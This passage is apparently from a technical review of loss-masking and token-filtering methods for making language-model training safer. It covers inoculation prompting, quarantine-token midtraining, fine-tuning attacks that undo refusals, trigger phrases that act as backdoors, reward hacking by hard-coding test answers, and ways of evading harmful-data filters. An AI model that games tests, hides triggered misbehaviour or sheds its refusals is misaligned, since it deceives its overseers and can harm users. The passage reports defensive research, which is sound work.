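They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including one of insecure code. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases. Without the instruction, the models still showed the narrow habits they were trained on, such as writing insecure code, perhaps because its wording described malice rather than coding errors. On the insecure code dataset, an instruction that described a coding assistant but mentioned no flaw did not reduce the misalignment.

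In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn a skill from data made up entirely of cheating solutions. They trained Qwen2-7B on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. Adding an instruction to the training prompts to write code that works only on that test made the trained model cheat less and solve more problems. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems than it had before training. Unrelated instructions, such as one about code style, worked much worse.

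The papers only partly document their masks. Tan and colleagues computed the loss only on assistant replies in the Qwen language experiments, so the instruction had weight 0. They ran the GPT-4.1 experiments through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and do not state the mask. According to documentation quoted in the forum post *How to assign weights during chat based fine tuning?*, the service trains on all assistant messages by default, which suggests that it masked the instruction too. Wichers and colleagues state a mask only for a sycophancy experiment. They adapted an earlier recipe that computed the loss on both prompt and reply, and changed it to compute the loss only on the reply.

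Both groups' experiments show that reading the instruction during training helps, but not how much the mask contributes, because neither group compared a masked instruction with a scored one.

### Why the behaviour may not appear without the instruction

Wichers and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model. Let T* be the rate of bad behaviour in the training data and Tₛ the rate at which the untrained model shows it when given the instruction. Training under the instruction can then raise the rate by at most T* − Tₛ. Let k be the share of that change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. The predicted change in ordinary use is

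change = k (T* − Tₛ)

If the data shows the behaviour 90% of the time, the instruction already produces it 70% of the time, and k is 1, the rate without the instruction rises by 20 points. For a model that never misbehaved at the start, plain training would raise the rate by 90 points.

The formula suggests that researchers can choose an instruction with little compute by trying several on the untrained model and keeping the one that produces the most bad behaviour. In four settings, the correlation between how much bad behaviour an instruction produced and how much protection it gave after training ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The formula also predicts that asking for one trait during training can stop the model from learning a related one. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on replies that were both empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning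 empathy, because playful replies already tend to be empathetic.

The formula does not hold in every case. None of the instructions made Qwen2-7B cheat before fine-tuning, so the formula predicts that they would give no protection, but they did. The model may have learned to follow the instructions during fine-tuning.

A model can also learn to show a trait only in contexts that resemble training. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*. It can happen with any fixed training prompt, and it can suppress the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Rephrasing the instruction from example to example weakened the link to one wording and restored the wanted trait, but it also brought back more of the unwanted trait. A drop in the unwanted trait is therefore weak evidence of inoculation unless the wanted trait survives.

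Developers may reduce this problem by inoculating only some examples. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything*, inoculating all the data led to substantial leakage of the unwanted trait. A stratified version cut the leakage to the level of models trained only on the wanted trait and preserved more of the wanted trait.

A model trained with inoculation prompts can still misbehave when something in a new prompt resembles the training context. Tan and colleagues tested models trained on insecure code with prompts that said the code was for teaching. With a system message about teaching a cybersecurity class, these models gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, although the message had no such effect on the original model. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of six models more likely to misbehave when asked to. They also saw signs that the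 protection weakens with longer training.

### A tag that the model reads but never writes

An instruction in plain English already has associations, so ordinary prompts can trigger the behaviour by accident. A newly invented token has none, so it avoids this problem but cannot inoculate a model until training gives it a meaning. Tan and colleagues found that the message "You are Alice" inoculated a model against speaking German only after they had trained the model to expect Alice to speak German.

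In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, to give meaning to a new token they called the quarantine token. They trained the 120-billion-parameter base version of Nemotron 3 Super on 600 million tokens of text. Half came from synthetic documents that showed AI systems behaving badly in "quarantine token" mode and explained that they behave well outside it. The other half repeated pretraining data.

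They then taught the model to chat, using data that never mentioned the token. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 18,447 examples of dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in every system message. They repeated this stage with replies in five styles, including German and Shakespearean English, to check whether harmless traits would still carry over. They left the token out when they tested the model.

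A model midtrained on documents that covered several kinds of bad behaviour had a misalignment rate of 0.21 on new requests for such advice, compared with 0.49 for a model without that midtraining. On six tests outside that domain, the average rates were 0.17 and 0.41, respectively. The reply styles still carried over.

### What masking the tag changed

During midtraining, O'Brien and colleagues set the loss to zero wherever the quarantine token was the target. The token remained in the model's input throughout the documents, but the model was never trained to produce it. They masked no other tokens, so the model was still trained on the harmful advice quoted in the documents.

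To test the effect of the mask, they trained a second 120B model with the same data, tokeniser and settings but no mask. The two runs differed in practice only during midtraining, because the later stages computed loss only on assistant replies, which never contained the token. Both models behaved equally well before the fine-tuning on bad advice. Afterwards, the masked model was markedly safer when tested without the token, averaged over the five styles. It also kept slightly more of its general ability, and the styles carried over about equally in both models.

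This is direct evidence that masking a tag can matter, even though the tag makes up a tiny part of the text. The documents averaged about 590 tokens, so if the tag appeared five times in a document of that length, the mask would remove less than 1% of the targets. But the comparison has only one midtrained model on each side, and the five styles show variation in the later fine-tuning, not between midtraining runs. The variation between midtraining runs is not negligible. When the researchers retrained the masked 120B model on a fresh sample of documents, its rates were 0.26 and 0.19 instead of 0.21 and 0.17.

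O'Brien and colleagues cannot explain why the mask helped, and the two explanations offered here are speculative. The unmasked model may sometimes write the token in a reply and then behave as if it were in quarantine mode. A developer could test this by blocking the token during generation. If the mask still helped, the cause would have to lie in the model's internal states. For example, the unmasked model learns to expect the token wherever an AI misbehaves, and its state when expecting the token might resemble its state after reading it.

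### How well the tag contained the behaviour

The bad behaviour remained in the model. Putting the quarantine token back into the system message raised misalignment to about the level of a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but without the special midtraining. Ordinary words could also restore much of the misalignment, as the table shows for the masked model.

| System message in the test | Misalignment on risky advice | Misalignment on other tests |
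|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant message | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| "Sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| "Simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| "Quarantine mode", without the token | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Before the fine-tuning on bad advice, all four messages gave rates of 0.00 and 0.02. The ordinary word "quarantine" worked almost like the token, even though the researchers had barred it from the synthetic documents. Masking the tag therefore does not keep similar words from acting as a trigger.

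Part of the protection was also unrelated to what the documents taught about bad behaviour. When the documents described harmless quirks, such as relating every answer to baking, or no change in behaviour at all, misalignment still fell by an average of 9 points on risky advice and 13 points elsewhere. Documents about unsafe behaviour lowered it by about 32 points on risky advice and 20 points elsewhere.

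The method did not beat ordinary inoculation prompting in supervised fine-tuning. An inoculation prompt asking for harmful advice led to less misalignment on risky advice, about the same on the other tests, and better transfer of some styles. Results were more mixed in reinforcement learning. When the reward depended only on giving dangerous advice, the model midtrained on several kinds of bad behaviour stayed near zero misalignment without the token in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. When the reward also depended on following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting did better.

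The results did not carry over reliably to other model sizes. The method worked inconsistently on a 30B model, and on a 550B model it reduced misalignment outside the advice domain but had little effect within it. The researchers had tuned their settings on the 120B model, so these failures may reflect the settings rather than model size. More data did not reliably help either. Raising synthetic text from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens increased one misalignment rate from 0.26 to 0.38 and the other from 0.19 to 0.26. The researchers suggest that the model may start to learn more from the examples of bad behaviour than from the condition attached to them.

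### Removing an instruction on purpose

Deleting an instruction before training is useful when the behaviour it produces is good. In deliberative alignment, a method from Guan and colleagues (2025), a reasoning model reads a safety specification and writes a reasoning trace and an answer that follow it. The developer then removes the specification and trains a model to produce the trace and answer from the user's prompt alone (*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, 2026).

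If the specification stays in the input at weight 0, the model might follow the rules only when it sees them, the same risk as with a masked system message that asks for refusals. STAR-S avoids this by dropping the specification from the input. The trace counts toward the loss, so any rules it cites become targets.

Deleting the instruction is dangerous when it encouraged bad behaviour. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025), a case study cited by Tan and colleagues, found that removing explanatory context increased reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. A developer who generates training replies with a special system message should therefore check what behaviour the message encouraged before a data-cleaning script removes it. Deletion makes sense for safe behaviour that the model should show everywhere. If the behaviour should stay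 confined, it is safer to start by keeping the message in the input and masking it.

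## Masking harmful tokens in fine-tuning data

An added instruction or tag works when a developer knows what is wrong with the data, but a company that lets customers fine-tune its model often doesn't. Suppose a heating firm uploads 5,000 answers to questions about boilers, and one useful answer includes two sentences on how to disable a gas safety valve. Dropping the whole answer would also discard its useful content. Masking the two sentences keeps the rest in the loss, but the company has to find them first.

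### Why a few tokens can undo refusal training

Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and harmful fine-tuning reverses that change in the same tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, in batches of 64. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, which is fewer than four passes through the data.

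The researchers measured the loss and gradient size at each position. Both were much larger at the first few tokens, because the aligned model assigns very little probability to a compliant opening. The model's predictions also moved furthest from their original values at those positions.

Harmless data can have a milder form of the same effect. Llama 2 7B Chat has learned to open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while many task datasets start directly with the answer. This mismatch also produces large gradients at the first tokens. Ten steps of fine-tuning on Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, raised the attack success rate to 22.1%, and a full run of more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the large early updates disturb refusal openings as a side effect. A filter for harmful text would remove nothing from such a dataset.

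### Limiting change at the first tokens

The simplest defence is to mask the first five tokens of every reply. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* that this made a model safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, but worse at the task the data was meant to teach. Some replies begin with the part that matters most, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

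Qi and colleagues keep these tokens in the loss but limit how far training can move them. Let r be the probability the model now gives a token, divided by the probability the original aligned model gave it. Their objective multiplies the token's gradient by

w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

At the start of training r is 1, so the weight is 1. The weight shrinks as training makes the token more likely, and faster when β is large. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that. The objective therefore acts like a mask that takes effect gradually during training. A harmful opening that started with a probability of one in a million is still very unlikely by the time it is masked.

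| Fine-tuning data (Llama 2 7B Chat) | Attack success, ordinary loss | Attack success, constrained | Task score, ordinary loss | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| 100 examples of an "absolutely obedient" persona | 79.5% | 8.1% | – | – |
| Harmful answers tied to a trigger phrase, tested with the phrase | 90.9% | 10.9% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
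| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint works because it is concentrated on the opening. With β at 0.1 everywhere, the harmful examples still produced an attack success rate of 86.2%. With β at 2 everywhere, the rate was 0.5%, but accuracy on school maths fell to 2.1%.

Because every weight starts at 1, the constraint does nothing at the first step, so Qi and colleagues raise the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. With the constraint in place, this warm-up reduced the attack success rate after training on harmful examples from 29.1% to 4.6%. With the ordinary loss, warm-up gave no protection against the 100 harmful examples. On the dialogue summaries, however, it was almost enough alone, cutting the rate from 23.4% to 3.8% without lowering the task score. For harmless data, warm-up is therefore worth trying first, before anything more complicated.

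The constraint has done worse on other models. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) reports a test on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, trained on maths problems with 5% harmful examples mixed in. Only 3% of the model's replies to HEx-PHI were safe, and its maths accuracy was 12.4%, compared with 33.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers suspect β needs careful tuning for each model.

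Protecting the opening also leaves the rest of the reply unprotected. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a coding model on harmful cybersecurity examples, then looked at 32 requests where the model still gave a refusal opening a probability of at least 0.9. In 22 of them, the reply began as a refusal but went on to harmful content. Their defence keeps the model's first-token predictions close to the aligned model's and also trains on complete refusals. The combination worked better than either part alone in all 15 comparisons.

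### Scoring every token in the dataset

Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning moved predictions toward those of a harmful model at some later positions, including on words that looked innocent. A mask over fixed positions misses these. Their method, TOSS, chooses the tokens in four steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on harmful requests with harmful answers, and another on a small sample of good task data.
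2. Run both copies over the customer's replies and record the probability that each copy gives every token.
3. Score each token by log p(harmful copy) − log p(task copy).
4. Rank all the tokens in the dataset together, mask the top 10% and fine-tune the original model on the rest.

A token with probability 0.30 in the harmful copy and 0.03 in the task copy scores 2.3. A token that both copies predict equally well scores 0, so an ordinary technical term should stay in the loss even if it is rare.

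The threshold applies to the whole dataset, so a harmful reply can have most of its tokens masked while an ordinary one has none masked. Masking 10% of each reply instead gave much worse safety. That version needlessly masks tokens in harmless replies and leaves most of each harmful reply unmasked.

The researchers tested TOSS on 90,000 ordinary examples mixed with 22,000 harmful ones. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. A judge model scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers on ordinary tasks to those of the model trained without a mask.

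| Training | Attack success on HEx-PHI | Harmfulness | Win rate on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 87.0% | 4.18 | 50.0% |
| Random 10% of tokens masked | 82.7% | 3.52 | 48.0% |
| Whole examples dropped (SEAL, an earlier method) | 73.9% | 3.02 | 57.4% |
| Top-scored 10% masked | 54.5% | 2.72 | 68.4% |
| Top-scored 10% masked, with a refined harmful copy | 43.6% | 2.09 | 68.9% |

Masking beat dropping whole examples on all three measures, but the model still failed to refuse about half of the harmful requests. The true failure rate may be lower, because the researchers counted refusals by keyword, which could miss the odd refusals the fine-tuned models sometimes gave ("Oh no, little one!"). The size of the mask probably also contributed, since harmful examples made up about a fifth of the dataset and a 10% mask may have left many harmful tokens in the loss. Masking more tokens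 improved safety further but eventually reduced performance on ordinary tasks.

The gain on ordinary tasks came mainly from the task copy. Ranking tokens by the task copy alone improved performance on those tasks but not safety, while ranking by the harmful copy alone improved safety but clearly hurt task performance.

### Constraining safety tokens instead of masking harmful ones

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) keep every reply token in the loss, including the harmful ones, and add a second loss that protects the model's tendency to refuse. Their safety tokens are entries in the vocabulary, not positions in a reply. They chose the 50 tokens whose average probability rose most from the base model to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, measured on the instruct model's own safe replies to harmful questions. The list includes "I", "cannot", "but" and the comma.

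Raising the logits of these 50 ordinary words by 5 in the base model cut its attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same to random tokens resulted in a rate of 35.0%.

The full loss is

L = L(reply) + 3 · L(safety)

The second term, the safety term, compares the model with a frozen copy of the aligned model at every position in the reply. It grows as the two models' relative probabilities for the 50 tokens diverge, and it ignores the rest of the vocabulary. With a mask, the tokens that stay in the loss can still weaken refusals, whereas the safety term penalizes this divergence whatever causes it.

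Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones, then tested it on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The original model's attack success rate was 7.0%.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary loss | Accuracy, safety term added | Attack success, ordinary loss | Attack success, safety term added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 81.7% | 80.9% | 94.5% | 29.5% |
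| Sentiment of reviews | 95.9% | 92.8% | 95.0% | 20.5% |
| News topics | 89.9% | 89.1% | 95.0% | 13.5% |

In the same maths test, Qi and colleagues' constraint left attack success at 80.0% and reduced accuracy to 56.0%, which is more evidence that its settings do not transfer well.

The aligned copy is a weaker guide on harmful text because its input during training includes the harmful request and the harmful answer so far, which makes it less likely to refuse. The researchers corrected for this by mixing in predictions that the copy made without the request in its input. On the news task, this correction cut attack success from 51.5% to 10.5%, more than any other part of the method.

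No experiment compares this method directly with TOSS, and the two were evaluated on different datasets and tests. A provider computes a mask once, before training, while the safety term requires running a frozen model alongside the one being trained. But the safety term doesn't depend on finding the harmful tokens, so it could help when the harm is spread thinly through the data.

### Masking the tokens behind emergent misalignment

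Emergent misalignment is a useful setting for testing a mask because the misalignment appears on prompts very different from the training data. If a mask prevents it, the mask has done more than remove answers to the test questions.

Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, used 6,849 medical questions with fluent but wrong answers, a total of 409,330 reply tokens. They began with a Llama 3.1 8B model that other researchers had already made broadly misaligned with a LoRA adapter trained on this advice. For each reply token, they computed

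score = log p(token, with the adapter) − log p(token, without it)

A high score means that the harmful update made the token more likely. The method needs no gradients, only a few runs of the model over the data. The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the sum of all positive scores.

The researchers then masked the top-scored 40% of tokens and fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, which uses the same tokeniser, so the mask carried over exactly. As a control, they masked the same number of tokens at random. They asked each trained model eight non-medical questions 100 times each, and GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 models.

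| Training | Misaligned, Llama | Misaligned, Qwen | Average coherence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87.9 |
| All reply tokens scored | 8.6% | 4.5% | 73.8 |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 6.4% | 75.2 |
| Top-scored 40% masked | 0.4% | 0.1% | 87.4 |

In Llama, high scores fell unusually often on words of reassurance and certainty, such as "completely", "safe" and "fine", and rarely on medical terms. Masud and Parvez suggest that the confident tone of the bad advice matters more than its medical vocabulary. The evidence is weaker in Qwen, where the rarity of these words explained most of the pattern.

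To see what the mask had kept the models from learning, they measured perplexity on 200 unseen wrong answers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower values mean better predictions. For Llama, perplexity on words expressing certainty was 8.0 with the random mask and 29.4 with the top-scored mask. On medical terms, it rose only from 4.2 to 5.4. Llama could still predict medical vocabulary fairly well after training with the top-scored mask, but without a figure for Llama before fine-tuning, we can't tell how much of that ability came from the fine-tuning data.

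The random control is also weaker than it looks, because it removes the same number of tokens but not the same amount of loss. High-scoring tokens tend to have high loss under the base model (the correlation is 0.68), and high-loss tokens produce larger gradients. The top-scored mask therefore probably removed much more than 40% of the training signal. The resulting model was close to the model before fine-tuning in both alignment and coherence, as it would be if it had learned very little. A fairer control would mask tokens with equally high loss, which Masud and Parvez leave to future work. Another would stop ordinary training early, when the model reaches the same loss on unseen answers as the masked model.

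The result shows that choosing which tokens to train on can nearly eliminate emergent misalignment in small models, though each condition had one training run. Because all the advice in the dataset was bad, the result doesn't show that the mask preserves what is useful in a customer's data. Unlike inoculation prompting, the method doesn't require anyone to describe the bad behaviour in advance, but it does require a model that has already learned that behaviour.

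Mixing in safety examples needs no mask. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares several changes that a fine-tuning service could make to training. Interleaving safety examples that an aligned and a misaligned model predict very differently worked best overall. It reduced emergent misalignment, and the models stayed coherent and could still learn harmless tasks.

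### What the scores cost and when they fail

The quality of a token score depends on the models used to compute it. Li and colleagues trained three versions of the harmful copy of Llama 2 7B Chat, on 1,300, 1,000 and 500 harmful examples. On HEx-PHI, GPT-4o preferred the models trained with the resulting masks to one trained without a mask about 70%, 56% and 44% of the time, so the mask from the weakest copy was worse than no mask.

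Refining the harmful copy largely fixed this. The researchers added the customer examples with the highest-scoring tokens to the copy's training data, then scored everything again. After two rounds, all three versions won about 74% of the time. But the method relies on the customer's data containing plenty of recognisable harm, because few tokens stand out when the damage comes from ordinary text. The researchers also tested a dataset with no explicitly harmful examples. Such data is known to weaken safety, but the unrefined mask won only 56% to 58% of safety comparisons on it.

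TOSS requires training two LoRA adapters and running both over the whole dataset. A provider can reuse the resulting mask for other models with the same tokeniser, but it is less effective. With a mask made using Llama 3 8B, the win rate on HEx-PHI was 88% for that model, 70% for a 1B model and 67% for a 3B model.

Another option is to score text with a guardrail model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe replies. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* uses one to score each partial reply after every five tokens. With a 2B guardrail on eight A40 GPUs, scoring 100 harmful examples took 0.43 minutes. At that rate, 100,000 examples would take about 7 hours, or 32 hours if the guardrail scored the reply after every token.

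### What a masked harmful passage still teaches

TOSS and TAME both leave masked tokens in the context. In TAME, the small model had all of the bad advice in its context during fine-tuning and still showed almost no misalignment, so having the advice in context was not enough to cause it.

Refusals are a harder case. If a mask covers 40 of the 100 tokens in a harmful answer, the other 60 still train the model to continue that answer, which could help attackers who supply its opening. Neither study ran that attack on its masked models, so developers who use such a mask should test for it. Masking the whole harmful passage instead of only its highest-scoring tokens would avoid training on the continuation.

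Qi and colleagues tied harmful answers to a phrase in the prompt. The phrase was outside the loss but still worked as a trigger, as in Kosireddy and Lucas's experiment. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers 90.9% of the time with the phrase and 7.6% of the time without it. To prevent this, the mask has to cover the harmful answers.

### When to drop the whole example

Most of these experiments mix ordinary examples with others that are harmful from start to finish, so a perfect filter could remove the harmful ones without losing anything useful. Li and colleagues did not train a model on the 90,000 ordinary examples alone, so their results don't show how close TOSS comes to a perfect filter.

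Real filters miss some examples. *Shape it Up!* compares a guardrail that drops whole examples with STAR-DSS, a method that weights each part of a reply separately. If the guardrail gives a safety score v to the reply so far, the loss on the next few tokens is

v · (ordinary loss) + (1 − v) · 0.5 · (divergence from the aligned model)

The table shows Llama 3.2 1B Instruct after training on maths problems with 5% harmful examples.

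| Training | Safe replies on HEx-PHI | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 5.2% | 33.0% |
| Flagged examples dropped | 41.8% | 34.7% |
| STAR-DSS | 85.5% | 36.4% |

The filter is easy to fool because it scores each example as a whole. In a dataset of only harmful answers, it missed 3%. When the researchers added a sentence to each answer denying that it contained anything harmful, it missed 34%. STAR-DSS scores the harmful part before it reaches the added sentence. However, STAR-DSS also trains the model to stay close to its aligned version, which the filter does not, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of STAR-DSS's gain comes from scoring smaller parts of each answer.

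The gap nearly closed when the provider also mixed in trusted safety examples. In a similar test with those examples, 83.3% of replies were safe with the filter and 86.1% with STAR-DSS. A provider can therefore start by dropping clearly harmful examples and adding safety data, and use token masks only for mixed cases such as the boiler answer.

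## Masking dangerous text during pretraining

The defences in the last section protect refusals that a model has already learned. A developer who controls pretraining can also influence whether the model learns dangerous material in the first place. Developers commonly run a classifier over the training text and drop the documents it flags. A loss mask is milder because the model still reads every document. Which method is better depends on whether the harm comes from the model writing such text or from it knowing what the text contains.

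### Recognising toxic text without writing it

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, call their method SLUNG, for "selective loss to understand but not generate". A classifier labels each token, with rₜ = 1 for a high-risk token and 0 for any other. The loss is

L = − Σₜ [ (1 − rₜ) log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) + rₜ f(xₜ) ]

In the masked version f is 0, which makes it an ordinary loss mask. In the unlikelihood version f is log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the token, so the loss rises as the high-risk token becomes more likely. The derivative of this penalty with respect to the token's logit is p, so it pushes hardest on tokens that are already likely, which makes labelling errors damaging. If the classifier mislabels a harmless word with a probability of 0.9, the penalty pushes that probability down strongly,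 whereas a mask would only drop the word from the loss.

The researchers tested both versions on OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had filtered toxic text out of its training data. They reran the last 1,020 steps of pretraining, about 4 billion tokens, from a late checkpoint and replaced about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that the original filter would have rejected. The classifier rated 97 million of the 212 million Reddit tokens as harmless, 81 million as possibly toxic and 34 million as definitely toxic. The masked version left both toxic groups out of the loss. The unlikelihood version penalised only the definitely toxic tokens, because penalising the possibly toxic ones too slightly degraded the model.

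To measure generation, they had each model continue 2,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and rated the continuations with an automatic classifier. To measure understanding, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

The original OLMo wrote the least toxic text, but its probe was the worst at recognising toxicity. A model trained on all the Reddit text with the ordinary loss wrote much more toxic text than any other. Both SLUNG models avoided most of that increase, and their probes recognised toxicity better than the ordinary-loss model's probe. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the gain came from reading toxic text, not from Reddit's style. The pattern held after instruction tuning.

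The masked model and the ordinary one were trained on the same kind of data, so the lower toxicity can be attributed to the mask. As Wang and colleagues raised the amount of toxic text from 20 to 320 million tokens, the masked model's output still became somewhat more toxic, though far less so than without the mask. The unlikelihood version did worse than the masked version on harmless Reddit text, with a perplexity of 17.9 compared with 17.1.

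A good probe score shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it when someone sends a toxic message. The researchers left resistance to jailbreaks for later work.

### Learning about people without naming them

In a second test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They trained only on the answers and labelled the authors' names as high-risk. Then they asked the model the questions and used GPT-4o to judge its replies.

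| Training | Replies containing an author's name | Fully correct | Some correct information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| All answer tokens scored | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model often copied the name from the question. The masked model usually wrote "he" or "she" instead, although its loss did not penalise names. A likely reason is that the model was still trained on answers that used pronouns in place of names. Suppose 70% of answers begin with a name and 30% with a pronoun. The ordinary loss teaches the model those proportions. Masking the names leaves only pronouns as scored first words, so training pushes the probability of a pronoun towards 100%. Masking a particular kind of token can therefore suppress it wherever other words appear in similar contexts.

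The questions already contained the names, so the test does not show whether someone could extract a name by describing the author. The masked model kept about three quarters of the fully correct answers, which is a success if the aim is to avoid printing names. But if the name belonged to a toxin and the facts described its preparation, masking the name would have hidden the least dangerous part. The labels have to cover the knowledge itself, and even then the masked text stays in the model's context.

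### Removing medical knowledge

Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested how much that context matters in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Models with dangerous skills would have been too large for them to train, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related subject a model should keep. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on educational web pages. They trained one series on all the text. For the others, they removed medical documents, masked the loss on medical tokens, or replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

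Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents spares a lot of harmless text. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical. Token filtering also catches medical passages in documents that the classifier did not flag, since 77% of all documents contained some medical tokens. The researchers found internal features of an existing model that respond to medical text and used them to label a sample. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels. It reads in both directions because a word like "virus" may refer to disease or computers depending on what follows.

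They expressed the effect as a compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train a filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. For the 1.8B model, token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for dropping documents. Models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, did slightly worse in biology and kept their performance on other subjects.

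However, loss on medical text makes masking look more effective than it is, because a model that never trained to predict medical words will predict them badly even if it understands them. How fast a model relearns is a better test, so the researchers fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered one. They included a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal representation of chosen text. In a separate experiment, they trained chat versions of the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests.

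| 1.8B model | Tokens needed to relearn, relative to RMU | Behaviour after refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | Not tested |
| Medical documents dropped | 1.5 | Refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones |
| Medical tokens masked | 3 | Slightly fewer medical refusals than the unfiltered model |
| Medical tokens removed | 13 | About twice as many medical refusals as the unfiltered model |

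The masked model relearned medicine with less than a quarter of the tokens the removal model needed. It may already have learned part of what medical words mean by using them as context, although the experiment does not isolate that cause.

The refusal result is more surprising, since a model would seem to need knowledge of a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford suggest that removal makes the task easier because the model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it has not. The masked model has read medical words throughout pretraining, which probably makes that distinction harder. A drawback of removal is that small models trained with token filtering were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who removes two subjects may be unable to train different rules for each.

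In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the mask 40% of the way through training made it roughly ten times less effective. SLUNG's toxicity test covered only the end of pretraining, on a model that had previously seen little toxic text, so the results may differ in a model trained with the mask from the start.

### How much protection removal gives

The 13-fold figure does not seem to hold generally. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical test with their own models and compared token removal with dropping medical documents. They also tried a more aggressive method, in which they followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one step of gradient ascent, which raises the loss, on the most medical of the dropped documents. The table gives the number of fine-tuning tokens needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers, as a multiple of the number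 needed after dropping documents alone.

| Parameters | Token removal | Dropped documents plus gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 2.2 | 20.4 |

In Rathi and Radford's largest models, removal needed almost nine times as many tokens as dropping documents. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, the advantage was never much more than a factor of two, though it grew with model size and their models were smaller. The studies also set their filters differently, and Glarou and Jaggi chose the removal rate so that each model would be about equally good at general text.

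Anyone with the weights and a modest collection of medical papers can undo much of this protection, at least in small models that never learned much medicine. At 1.03 billion parameters, the model with dropped documents caught up after training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, and the token removal model after about 230,000. Gradient ascent raised the number of tokens needed to 2.09 million, which is still only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. On medical test questions, gradient ascent's advantage over token removal had disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

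Gradient ascent trains the model to avoid text like the dropped documents, much as the unlikelihood loss trains it to avoid high-risk tokens. Restricting gradient ascent to the medical tokens in those documents did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology but also made relearning easier. Glarou and Jaggi think errors in the token labels may be partly responsible.

### Why toxicity and technical knowledge differ

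The SLUNG and medical experiments use the same mask but have opposite criteria for success. Wang and colleagues want the model to learn from toxic text in its context and represent it well in its hidden states, because a moderation model has to recognise such text. Rathi and Radford want to prevent learning from medical text in context, so that the model has little medical understanding that could later be recovered.

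Toxic text is mostly made of common words. A model trained without toxic documents still learns those words and could combine them into an insult, so filtering out the documents does little to remove the ability. Filtering does make toxicity harder for the model to recognise, because a sentence's toxicity depends on how it uses the words. Technical knowledge depends more on specialised terms and facts that appear in few other places, so a model trained without them lacks much more of the information it would need.

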